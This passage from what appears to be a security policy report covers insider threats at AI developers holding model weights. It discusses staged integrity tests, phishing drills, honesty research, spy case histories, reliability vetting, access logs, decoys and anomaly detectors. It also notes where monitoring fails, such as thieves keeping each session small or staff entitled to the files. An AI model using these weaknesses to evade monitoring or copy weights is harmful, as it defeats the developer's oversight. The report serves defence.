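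### Announced or secret

City Journal reports that New York's police department kept one of its testing programmes so quiet that most officers first learned of it from a newspaper, because the department thought secrecy made it more effective. Baltimore's police commissioner, Darryl De Sousa, instead announced random tests publicly in 2018 and gave examples, such as cash left on a park bench, according to Police Magazine's *Baltimore Officers to Face Integrity Tests, New Commissioner Says* (2018). De Sousa resigned that May after federal prosecutors charged him with failing to file tax returns, an offence that a test like the one with the cash would not have detected.

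A secret testing programme may record more natural behaviour, but it can't deter employees who don't know about it. A developer that wants to deter misconduct should announce that it runs tests but keep the dates and scenarios secret.

An announced programme deters more when a larger share of suspicious approaches are staged. If foreign recruiters contact five employees a year and the developer stages five approaches, a tempting offer has a 50 per cent chance of coming from the security team. If the developer stages 45, the chance is 90 per cent. Real approaches are presumably uncommon, so a modest number of staged ones could make accepting any offer look foolish. A competent recruiter would respond by doing more to prove that the offer was genuine, but this would at least make recruitment slower and more expensive.

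### Refusing and reporting

It makes sense to score refusal and reporting separately in staged tests. An engineer who ignores a recruiter protects the company once, but reporting the approach also lets the security team warn colleagues whom the same recruiter may contact next.

Employees report phishing emails much less often than security teams would like. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing drills involving 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on the link in 12.5 per cent of the emails and reported only 5.6 per cent.

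Such a low rate can be enough to detect a mass attack. If 100 people receive the same phishing email and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is above 99 per cent. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes a trial at a financial technology company in which somebody reported the email before anybody clicked in 36 to 55 per cent of the combinations of email and training group. But a human recruiter usually works on one person at a time. If that person has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the company will learn of only one approach in 20. A developer should set a much higher target for reports of recruiters than for reports of phishing, and phishing results give it no reason to assume that it is meeting that target.

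### The evidence that tests deter

RAND says, without citing a source, that some integrity tests deter misconduct, and it may be referring to the police programmes. DCAF calls deterrence proven, citing evidence that internal reports of corruption rose by 58 per cent in Moldova after testing began and that New York officers reported many more attempted bribes.

An increase in reported bribe offers is welcome, but it does not show that fewer officers took bribes. Some officers may have reported offers because they suspected a test, while still accepting money from people they knew. DCAF also cites research finding that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. That is a reason to expect testing to work, but none of this evidence compares officers who faced tests with similar officers who did not.

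In a field experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied a telephone fundraising company that called donors back to check whether employees had invented pledges. Employees made more false claims when they saw fewer of them caught, though many stayed honest even when cheating looked safe. A staged test is a different kind of check, but it also raises the apparent risk of being caught, so it could plausibly deter employees who would cheat if it looked safe. It might do little to deter someone who acts out of conviction or fear.

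Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, describe a phishing trial by Daniele Lain and colleagues in which some staff received training and others only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. The two groups did equally well afterwards. Fear of consequences may explain this, or the email may have reminded people that phishing exists. RAND's statement is therefore plausible for small, calculated misconduct but untested for the theft of model weights.

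### Large trials of phishing drills

Phishing drills are the only staged tests that have been studied in large randomised trials. Ho and colleagues followed 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, through eight months of drills in 2023. They randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Averaged across the emails, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower for trained staff than for the control group. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds.

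The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about a change to the holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. A security manager could therefore make the same workforce look careful or gullible by choosing different emails, or report an improvement after sending less tempting ones. Failure rates from two staged tests are comparable only if the tests were equally tempting.

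Rozema and Davis controlled for this by rating emails for difficulty. Among 12,511 employees, click rates rose from 7 per cent for easy emails to 15 per cent for hard ones, and training had no significant effect on clicking or reporting. But the control group had only 462 people and about a tenth of people clicked, so chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by nearly three percentage points either way. The trial therefore could not have ruled out a benefit as small as the one in San Diego.

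The share of people who have failed at least once rises steadily as tests are repeated. In San Diego, 9.7 per cent had clicked after one month and 56 per cent after eight. A developer that barred employees from sensitive work after a single failure would soon exclude most of them.

### Does honesty carry over from one situation to another?

A staged test is useful for judging a person only if their conduct in the test resembles their conduct elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May investigated this in *Studies in Deceit* (1928), giving nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's exam answers, handed the papers back with a key for the children to mark their own work, and then checked the marked papers against the copies for altered answers. In another, the children handled a puzzle that contained a coin,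 and the researchers counted the coins afterwards.

Children who cheated in one situation were only slightly more likely to cheat in a different one. The average correlation between tests was about 0.23, but it was much higher between similar tests, such as two exams with the same chance to copy. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. In 1963, Roger Burton reanalysed their data and also found a modest general tendency to be honest.

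The average of several tests predicts a person's conduct better than a single test, but the improvement is limited. If conduct in any two situations correlates at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with conduct in one new situation at *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.23, the correlation is 0.37 for five tests and 0.42 for ten, and no number of tests could raise it above √0.23, or 0.48. Even 0.48, which would be good for a hiring test, is far too weak to show that a particular engineer will refuse a particular bribe.

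Modern experiments show links of similar strength. Jan Potters and Jan Stoop (2016) let students cheat in a laboratory game and then deliberately overpaid some of them by bank transfer. Cheating in the game correlated at 0.31 with keeping quiet about the extra money. Other researchers have linked misreporting dice rolls or coin tosses for money to fare dodging in Lyon, absenteeism among government nurses in India and misbehavior at Swiss schools. Most of the samples were small, and the misconduct was minor and common.

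The link between cheating in a staged test and wanting a particular kind of job can differ between countries. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that Indian students who cheated on a dice task were more likely to want government jobs, while Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark.

Two famous findings about encouraging honesty failed altogether in repeat experiments. One was that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, which 19 laboratories could not reproduce in 2018. The other was that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The researchers who reported it could not replicate it in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper the next year over evidence of fabricated data. A developer should not expect much from reminding employees to be honest or changing where they sign a form. Ding signed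 a code of conduct and later signed a false statement that he had deleted Google's files.

Phishing drills measure attention more than honesty, but their results also depend on both the person and the situation. In Hydari and colleagues' data, 20 per cent of people who clicked on one drill email clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, and the tendency to click again was stronger when the two emails used similar tricks. Reporting was much more consistent. Of those who reported one email, 43 per cent reported the next, compared with 4 per cent of the others. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 for clicking and a little under 0.4 for reporting.

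The San Diego results support the same conclusion. If everyone there had been equally likely to click each month, about 1 per cent of staff would have failed four or more drills, but 3.5 per cent did. A few people need extra help or tighter technical protection, but most of those who fail a given drill will pass the next.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer stages *n* approaches to randomly chosen employees and nobody fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the highest failure rate compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

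| Clean tests | Failure rate could still be as high as | Expected failures if all 3,000 staff faced the same test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 417 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 146 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 6 |

Running 300 tests would be expensive, and even if nobody failed, the result would be consistent with 30 people in a company of 3,000 failing if tested. That upper bound of 1 per cent assumes that every test worked. If employees missed the bait as often as the New York officers did, in 15 cases out of 40, only about 188 of the 300 tests would count, and the bound would rise to 1.6 per cent.

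The larger problem is that the bound applies only to the temptation the testers staged. Engineers who turn down $500 an hour from an unknown consultancy might accept a $10 million stake in a start-up, or give in to a threat against a parent. No responsible employer would stage that threat, although RAND's experts rated extortion as a likely way for a capable attacker to get help. Running 3,000 tests of the consultancy offer instead of 300 would tighten the bound for that offer without showing how engineers would respond to the threat.

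Repeated tests of one person have the same limit. If a custodian of the weights passes a test every month for five years, the 60 clean results still do not rule out a failure rate of up to 5 per cent per test. Someone already working for a foreign state would probably pass every test, because they do not need a second recruiter and would gain credit by promptly reporting the fake one.

### Entrapment and labour law

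In the United States, entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge when government agents induce someone to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. It does not generally stop a private company from disciplining an employee who fails the company's test, but it could matter if the developer runs the test with the FBI or hopes for a prosecution. Australian law has no such defence, according to evidence in the Parliament of Australia report, but courts can exclude evidence that investigators obtained improperly. The police forces of New South Wales and Western Australia knew of no Australian case that had failed because of an integrity test.

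Australian rules for undercover operations do not let police induce an offence that the person would not otherwise have intended to commit. That principle is worth following in tests of employees even where the law does not require it. Leaving a wallet on a table to see whether someone takes it meets the standard. Befriending a lonely engineer for weeks and then begging for help probably does not, though a real intelligence officer might do that. The developer has to accept that fair tests will be easier to pass than some real approaches.

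Several American laws restrict what private testers can do:

- **Organising.** The National Labor Relations Act protects most non-managerial employees who discuss pay and conditions or organise together. A tester who posed as a union organiser, or drew staff into complaints about management, could expose the company to a charge of unlawful surveillance.
- **Recording.** California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, so testers there may have to rely on written messages or notes.
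- **Impersonation.** Pretending to be a federal official can be a crime.
- **Discrimination.** A developer that sent fake recruiters only to its Chinese-born staff would invite a claim under Title VII.

A fake journalist is a particularly bad character to use in a staged test, because employees may lawfully talk to the press about some matters, and penalising them for it would discourage their colleagues from speaking up about safety. Developers need separate legal advice for offices outside the United States. European data-protection law, for example, limits covert monitoring of staff.

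### Trust, misuse and the consequences of failing

Police unions in Australia argued that a force that depends on trust should not tell its members that it distrusts them. Mick Palmer, a former head of the Australian Federal Police, predicted "rancour and indignation" among the rank and file. Tony Flack, a detective superintendent in Western Australia, where police already ran targeted tests, replied that officers would complain about random tests at first and then "get over it". He thought they would judge the programme by whether managers used it maliciously. The Commonwealth Ombudsman doubted that testing prevented corruption, but understood from forces abroad that staff eventually supported it as a way to control corrupt colleagues.

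The witnesses were giving opinions, and none offered measurements of morale before and after testing. Police have more reason than researchers to put up with testing, since they work under oath and have powers over the public. An AI researcher who resents being tested by a fake recruiter can move to a competitor within weeks.

Integrity tests that are badly designed or deliberately misused can harm honest people, despite an Australian slogan, repeated by DCAF, that honest officers have nothing to fear from testing. For example, someone who plugs in a USB stick to find its owner is honest but fails a badly designed test. Jim Torr, of the federal police union, described how a corrupt manager could misuse testing by sending a junior whistleblower a few improper emails, then dismissing the whistleblower for how they handled the emails. He wanted an outside body to approve each test and to ask,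 for example, why one sergeant had faced eight tests without failing any. The union favoured ACLEI for this role, according to the Parliament of Australia report. Templeman (2023) told the Australian parliament that ACLEI has since become part of a national anti-corruption commission.

In New York, an outside body reviews the police department's tests. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption, which the mayor set up in 1995, reported in its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) that it had reviewed the NYPD's testing programme during the previous year. A developer could ask a lawyer and a board member, both outside the security team's chain of command, to approve every scenario and every list of names. These reviewers should limit how often anyone can be tested without new evidence and make sure that executives are tested too.

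What happens to employees who fail affects what the tests achieve. UC San Diego Health promised its staff that drill results would not affect their employment, which probably made the drills easier to accept. But Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one drill made people 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. They suspect that a harmless failure can embolden people. The effect largely disappeared when the page people saw after clicking used an emotional appeal or showed them how to report suspicious emails.

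A reasonable scheme would match the response to what the failed test reveals. Someone who opens a device they found or approves an irregular request needs a prompt explanation of the mistake, and the security team should ask whether the procedure is too awkward to follow. Someone who agrees to sell a training method has shown that they are willing to commit a serious breach. The developer should suspend that person's access the same day, look for earlier leaks and hear their explanation before deciding whether to dismiss them. The employee may say that they recognised the test and played along, so the testers need a full record of the exchange.

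Passing a staged test should earn an employee very little. DCAF reports that many police forces require officers to pass an integrity test before promotion, but one pass barely changes the odds that someone is honest, and a spy seeking promotion would be on guard. The developer should tell employees afterwards that they faced a test, thank those who reported it and leave everyone's access limits unchanged.

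## Reviewing people who already have access

Most known insiders seem to have joined their employer without any plan to betray it, as the British review of insider cases found. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department without permission, and in 74 cases found no evidence that the person had chosen the job in order to take anything.

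People can decide to sell secrets at any stage of their careers. Robert Hanssen first did so about three years after joining the FBI, Harold Nicholson about 14 years after joining the CIA, and Aldrich Ames after more than 20 years at the CIA. Long service is therefore no reason to stop reviewing someone.

One exception was Kendall Myers, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in the late 1970s and told to look for a government job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department and spied for Cuba, with his wife's help, for about 30 years. A reviewer looking for changes in Myers would probably have found none, because he was already working for Cuba when he arrived.

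### Motives and life crises

Much of the evidence comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after the Navy radioman John Walker turned out to have run a spy ring. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used the centre's records on 209 Americans who spied or committed related offences. The table gives each person's only or main motive, excluding the few who acted mainly for thrills or recognition.

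| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Anger at treatment, usually at work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wish to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The people in the third group were also older. Just over half were at least 40 when they began, compared with a quarter of those who started in the 1980s.

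The absence of coercion since 1980 is surprising, because RAND's experts rated extortion a likely way for a capable attacker to get help. It may be partly because Herbig studied only American citizens, whereas many AI researchers are foreign nationals whose families another government could threaten. Known cases also overrepresent clumsy spies. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* reports that the authorities caught almost 40 per cent of volunteers before they passed any secrets, but only 7 per cent of recruited spies. Agents coerced by professionals may likewise be caught less often.

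People motivated by money are not necessarily in debt. Money was the most common motive among the people Jaros and colleagues studied, but only 21 of the 83 had shown any of the financial warning signs in the government's vetting guidelines, and the researchers attributed this to greed. Herbig found debt problems in a third of her cases, so it is unclear how often debt explains a financial motive. Both studies relied on public sources, which may leave out a person's debts.

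Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that a quarter of 150 spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, trouble at work, such as a demotion, a lost clearance or refused leave, contributed to the decision in 20 of the 83 cases, while a marriage or relationship problem did so in only eight.

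None of these studies compared spies with honest colleagues, who also get divorced and miss promotions. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would spy, that a quarter of spies have a crisis beforehand, and that 10 per cent of honest employees have one over a similar period. Learning that somebody has had a crisis then raises the chance that they would spy from 0.1 per cent to only 0.25 per cent. Herbig and Wiskoff found that four fifths of the spies had shown at least one of the official warning signs, but concluded that the signs cannot predict spying because so many other people with clearances show them too.

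These findings can still help managers decide when to take extra care. Employers can choose how they deliver a demotion, even though they cannot prevent other stressful events such as a divorce. Shaw, Fischer and Rose (2009), in *Insider Risk Evaluation and Audit*, report that in many cases of computer sabotage and similar offences, the employer's response to a troubled employee made matters worse. Jaros and colleagues recommend training the people who deliver bad news to calm disputes, and ensuring that anyone dismissed loses access. Before an AI developer demotes an engineer who can copy model weights, it should decide who will have the conversation, whether the engineer's access will change that day and who will check on them the following week.

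### How a nuclear reliability programme works

RAND suggests the US Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program as a template for reviewing staff with direct access to model weights. The programme covers military staff and contractors whose duties involve nuclear weapons, including those who guard or maintain the weapons and those who could launch them.

A certifying official, often the candidate's commander, decides whether to admit them. The official interviews the candidate, reads their personnel file and the results of their security investigation, and gets advice from a medical professional who has examined their health records. Certification is a judgement that the person is currently fit for these particular duties, so the official can reverse it.

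After certification, supervisors watch for changes in behaviour, and medical staff tell the official about any condition or treatment that might affect the person's reliability. Members must also report their own problems and any they notice in colleagues. A new prescription, heavy drinking, an arrest or a bereavement could all matter.

If a concern arises, the official can take someone off nuclear duties immediately, without first deciding that they are unreliable. A technician might be away from weapons for a few days while taking strong painkillers after dental surgery, or for months during alcohol treatment. The official then either returns the person to duty or withdraws the certification. The Energy Department runs a similar programme with a full review every year. Under its rules, immediate removal is a precaution and not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay or benefits.

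In the mid-1970s, the Defense Department withdrew certification each year from about 5,000 of roughly 120,000 people, or 4 per cent. Drug and alcohol abuse were among the main reasons. At that rate, a developer with 20 people who can copy its weights would permanently remove one about every 15 months, in addition to temporary absences, so it would need trained substitutes. The rate would probably be lower among AI engineers than among young soldiers in the 1970s. The Defense Department rate also doesn't show how many of the people removed would have done harm.

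The duty to report colleagues can fail across a whole unit. By the end of January 2014, the US Air Force had suspended 92 of about 190 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana over cheating on proficiency tests. Some had shared answers, and others had known about it but had not reported it. All of them belonged to the reliability programme, but investigators discovered the cheating only because they were looking into drug use. Commanders had treated perfect scores as necessary for promotion, which gave officers a strong reason to cheat and to protect each other.

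### Bruce Ivins and the biological laboratories

Bruce Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Ivins was responsible, but he killed himself before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. Scientists who reviewed the case for the National Research Council in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

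Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the Army had missed serious warnings about him. An expert panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff examined his medical records and reported in 2011 that what they contained should have disqualified him from working with anthrax. In 2000 he had told a counsellor that he had planned to poison a young woman. According to the panel, he had given the Army permission to see his records, but nobody followed up.

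After 2008, officials and advisers considered much tougher screening for scientists who handle the most dangerous germs and toxins, including psychological tests, drug tests and credit checks. The FBI already searched databases for a fixed list of disqualifying facts, such as a serious conviction. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports 192 rejections from 31,349 applications, or 0.6 per cent. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 succeeded.

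The committee concluded in its 2009 report that no single test could screen out every potential terrorist. One reason was the low base rate, which also undermines polygraph screening. Personality tests for mental illness are also of little use, since research has found that most terrorists are not mentally ill. The committee recommended keeping the existing check but letting people who failed it explain the circumstances on appeal.

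The Saathoff panel's finding is compatible with this because the two groups were judging different kinds of evidence. A personality test estimates a general tendency, whereas Ivins's records contained a specific account of a plan to kill someone. A developer can reasonably be sceptical of personality tests and still act on evidence of a specific plan.

The National Research Council had more confidence in continuing attention from managers and colleagues. In its 2009 report, it argued that truly spontaneous attacks are rare, that most people give some sign of their intentions beforehand, and that staff will probably miss these signs without training. This is plausible, but it rests largely on case histories, which investigators write when they already know the outcome. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that, without controlled research, nobody knows whether people with many warning signs are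 much more likely to offend than people with few.

In 2012, the US government began to require initial and continuing assessments of anyone with access to the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as Tier 1. According to *Personnel Reliability*, a guide from the US health department's emergency preparedness agency (ASPR), some laboratories go further and run programmes based on those in the military. These can include yearly medical examinations, random drug tests and repeated psychological evaluations. The guide advises laboratories to weigh such measures against the harm they may do to research.

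ASPR also cites a warning that traditional nuclear programmes are poorly suited to germs, partly because a thief can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. Model weights pose a similar problem because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inventory check that would reveal a missing warhead would not reveal the theft.

### Continuous record checks

The US government used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances about every five years and those with secret clearances about every ten. If nobody reported an arrest or bankruptcy, the government would learn of it at the next investigation, on average two and a half years later for top secret clearances and five for secret ones. Continuous vetting replaces these periodic reinvestigations with automated searches of criminal, financial, terrorism and public records. By October 2021, the Defense Department had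 enrolled all of its roughly 3.6 million people with clearances. When a search produces an alert, an analyst checks that it concerns the right person and is serious enough to investigate.

Faster database searches help only if the misconduct leaves a record outside the workplace. Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. His supervisors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence and warned him about looking at material unrelated to his job. Air Force investigators later found that some members of his unit had deliberately failed to report all they knew to security officials, and a database search could not have supplied that information.

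Spies can pass repeated checks too. Herbig and Wiskoff identified at least six Americans who went through screening and kept their clearances while spying.

A private developer can pay a background-check company to watch for new criminal records if employees give permission and the developer follows the same notice rules as in hiring, but the developer would not receive the government's intelligence files. Few well-paid engineers are likely to be arrested in a given year, and most alerts would probably concern offenses like drunk driving. The developer might learn more by asking custodians of the weights every six months about outside jobs, new companies, large investments and approaches from recruiters. A thief could lie, as Linwei Ding did to Google's investigator, but a false written answer about an executive post at another company would justify immediate suspension and a full search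 of the person's file transfers.

### Bunn and Sagan's lessons from other industries

Nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected insider failures from governments, armies and businesses in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn managers not to assume that insider problems happen only in other organisations, that background checks will prevent them, or that colleagues will recognise obvious warning signs.

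One of their examples is Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In June 1984 she sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, and that October two of her Sikh bodyguards shot her. One had guarded her for years. A review on a fixed timetable might have missed that an event outside work had changed how far she could trust him. But removing every Sikh guard would have punished many loyal people for their religion. A developer faces a similar difficulty when a political crisis puts new pressure on employees from one country. It can brief everyone with sensitive access on how recruiters may exploit the crisis, and offer help to anyone whose relatives receive threats.

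Their account of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, shows why managers may ignore warning signs. Colleagues had heard him defend suicide bombing, but his superiors wrote favourable evaluations and transferred him. Confronting Hasan would have meant paperwork and possibly a discrimination complaint, while transferring him passed the problem to another unit. AI companies often reorganise their teams, so when an employee changes teams, the new manager should be told about any unresolved security concerns.

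Bunn and Sagan also say employers can reduce resentment, for instance by dealing with bullying managers and providing a complaints process that staff trust. In the Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon study of computer sabotage, 92 per cent of the insiders acted after a negative event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Saboteurs want to hurt their employer, so the figure is probably lower for thieves; Ding, for example, apparently had no grievance against Google.

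### Adapting the review to an AI company

The table shows one way to adapt the nuclear programme for the few people who can copy model weights or change the controls that protect those weights.

| Part of the review | Nuclear weapons programme | Possible version at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | The certifying official approves the person | A senior manager outside the person's team approves access for one year |
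| Medical input | A professional examines health records | Confidential support, with medical questions only where the law allows them |
| Supervisor's input | Supervisors watch continuously for changes | A short review twice a year of rule-breaking, disputes and outside work |
| Duty to report | Members report their own and colleagues' problems | Staff report recruiters' approaches, threats, outside interests and serious security breaches |
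| Temporary removal | The person leaves nuclear duties at once | The person loses access to weights but keeps their pay, stock and other work |
| Return to duty | The official restores the person once the concern is resolved | A second manager decides by a fixed date and gives reasons |

The medical part is the hardest to copy. Federal disability law generally lets a private employer ask current staff medical questions only if the questions are job-related and necessary for the business. The employer usually needs objective evidence that a condition impairs someone's work or makes them dangerous. Regulators accept some routine examinations for jobs such as policing, but that exception may not cover a developer that examines all its engineers who handle model weights every year. California also protects most employees who use cannabis outside working hours.

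High pay makes financial reviews less informative. A new sports car may draw attention to a soldier, but it would not draw attention to an engineer with several million dollars in stock. Money worries would not have been an obvious clue in the case of Ding, who wanted to run his own company. Undisclosed business interests are probably a better subject for review than spending.

Mobility is a bigger problem, because researchers can leave for a competitor far more easily than soldiers can leave the forces. A researcher may also have only one or two yearly reviews before moving on. The developer should therefore also review people when they transfer to more sensitive work, return from long leave or resign. The review at resignation is urgent, since xAI says Xuechen Li uploaded its data three days before he resigned. A departing custodian should lose access to the weights on the day they give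 notice, and the security team should check their recent data transfers.

Limiting intrusive reviews to a small group makes them easier to accept. If 20 custodians receive extra pay for the inconvenience and can return to ordinary research whenever they like, anyone who objects to the questions has a reasonable alternative. Asking 3,000 employees the same questions would cost far more and drive away people who never had access to the weights.

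### Help or punishment for people in difficulty

Someone who expects to lose their job for admitting a problem has a strong reason to hide it. Airline pilots are in this position because a medical diagnosis can ground them. In a study published in 2022, William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots, and 56 per cent said they had avoided or delayed care, or withheld information, because they feared losing their medical certificate. Pilots with such experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

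The worst outcome of such secrecy was the Germanwings crash of 2015. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, had hidden his illness from his employer. He deliberately flew the airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators thought he probably feared losing his career, and noted that he had no insurance to replace his income if he became unfit to fly.

A stricter review can therefore find fewer problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 employees develop a serious problem in a year. Under a supportive policy, 18 disclose it and reviewers find a fifth of the other 12, so the developer learns of about 20. Under a punitive policy with reviewers who are twice as good at finding hidden problems, three disclose and reviewers find two fifths of the other 27, so the developer learns of about 14. The supportive policy also tends to reveal problems earlier, when they are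 easier to solve.

A 2009 National Research Council report describes a pilots' union program that could serve as a model. Trained volunteers talk privately to pilots whose colleagues think stress or conflict has made them unfit to fly. The volunteers keep no written records, never represent the pilot to management, and can refer pilots to outside mental health specialists. Airlines support the program partly because it saves them money. Industry normally returns people to safety-sensitive jobs after treatment, according to the report.

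A counsellor who offers confidential help might learn of a real danger and keep it secret. The developer should therefore tell staff in advance what counsellors will report, such as a credible threat of violence, within the limits of medical privacy law. Depression, divorce or debt should stay private unless the employee asks for a change of duties. Employees should be able to take a break from sensitive work without explaining why.

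The same approach can weaken blackmail. The psychiatrist David Charney, who interviewed Hanssen in prison, argues on the website NOIR4USA that stress and bad luck turn people into insider spies. He has proposed that the government give spies a way to surrender without going to prison. A company cannot promise immunity from prosecution, but it can promise not to fire an employee who promptly reports doing a small favour for a suspicious contact, as long as the employee has not handed over weights or important secrets. The recruiter can then no longer threaten to get the employee fired over that first favour.

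Some people would abuse a forgiving policy, and a trained spy could use a minor confession to appear honest. The developer can limit the damage by suspending access to the weights while it investigates any report that involves an outside contact. It should apply this rule equally to respected senior researchers. If the investigation finds nothing, it should restore access and leave no lasting mark on the person's record.

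## Monitoring, reports from colleagues and protection for dissent

If managers review employees every six months, an employee has months between reviews to copy files or make a deal with a recruiter. Computer records and reports from colleagues can reveal problems during that time. But they also raise false alarms, and a company can misuse them against employees who warn that it is acting unsafely.

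### Logs, anomaly detection and decoys

An access log records which account opened a file and when. RAND recommends logging access to the model weights even at SL1, its lowest security level. At SL2, the developer also logs changes to any code that could expose the weights, and stores the entries where nobody can edit them. At SL4, the entries go to a separate network through hardware that passes data in only one direction, so even an administrator cannot change them.

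A log helps only if somebody examines it. Google had records of Linwei Ding's uploads, but they went unread. From SL3 upward, people check a sample of interactions with the weights, and software looks for anomalies, such as a jump in outgoing data, unusually long connections or large outputs that are not readable text. The software has to add up each person's activity across many sessions, because a patient thief would keep every session small. At SL4, the developer lists the few kinds of communication it understands, and anything else raises an alert. This is practical for a server that does the same few jobs, but it would produce constant alerts on a researcher's laptop.

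A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake target designed to be tempting, such as RAND's example of a false copy of the model weights on a poorly secured server that no employee is supposed to use. Almost any access to the decoy is worth investigating, whereas ordinary anomaly detection has to pick out a suspicious access from millions of innocent ones.

RAND includes decoys at SL3 but notes that they are controversial and that many experts think them ineffective. It doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that an engineer who maintains the real weights knows where they are and would never open the fake. Decoys should work better against people who have to search, such as a hacker using a stolen account or an employee exploring other teams' projects. Backup software and AI agents that index files can also set them off. A developer can test its decoys by checking whether a red team with employee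 credentials touches them.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The most relevant evidence comes from Google, where *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that has searched the company's records for insider threats since 2018. One neural network turns facts about an employee, such as their role, team and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document or database table, based on who has opened it before. The networks are trained to produce lists that are close together for normal accesses and far apart for invented, mismatched ones, so Google needs no examples of real theft. When an employee opens something far from their usual work, the two lists are far apart.

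Facade discards an unusual access if several people in similar jobs opened similar files at about the same time, since they probably had a shared reason. It groups the remaining unusual accesses by person so an analyst can judge them together.

Google tested Facade by mixing simulated attacks into real activity at the company. The system could identify attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01 per cent of users a day. With 100,000 employees, there would be at most ten false alarms a day, which matches the number of cases Google wanted its analysts to review. At the same rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would get at most about 110 a year, although its system would have less data to learn from. Google accepted missing more attacks to keep false alarms this low. Facade also relies on rogue employees behaving unusually for their job, so it would probably have had difficulty detecting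 Ding, whose job entitled him to read the files he took.

Most published detectors have been tested on easier data. Many researchers use the CERT dataset, an invented set of office records in which honest employees behave far more predictably than real ones. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that detectors tested on it still often report false-alarm rates of around 1 per cent. At a company that logs ten million events a day, even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alerts daily. *Chimera* (2025) adds that companies keep changing their software, which changes what normal activity looks like.

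*Adaptive Detection and Policy Transformation for Insider Threats* (Harrell, Master and Dietz, 2023) tested a simpler method on the invented records. The method gives employees points for actions such as emailing large files outside the company, then ranks them by how far their recent score departs from their own normal level. The data contained 40 offenders among about 2,000 users. At the same rate, a developer with 3,000 staff would have 60, so success on these data is weak evidence that the method would find one or two offenders among that many staff.

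*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large technology company with 35 kinds of logs and 26 kinds of attacks, including the theft of model weights. The results depend strongly on how many false alarms analysts can tolerate, as the table shows.

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| Known suspicious patterns, all alerts | 4,640 | 73% |
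| The same patterns, highest-ranked alerts only | Up to 100 | 1% |
| Weak signals about the same person or device combined | Up to 10 | 49% |
| Signals also combined across linked people and devices, with tuned rules | Up to 1 | 65% |
| A complete system with a language model at the end | 5.8 | 61% |

The complete system found only 17 per cent of attacks of the kinds that Canale had not used to tune it. In a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which covered only log-ins, his methods found the red team within the permitted number of false alarms only once. A developer should therefore distrust a vendor's detection rate unless the vendor measured it on the developer's own logs, with attacks that the system's designers had not seen.

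### Using AI to search staff activity

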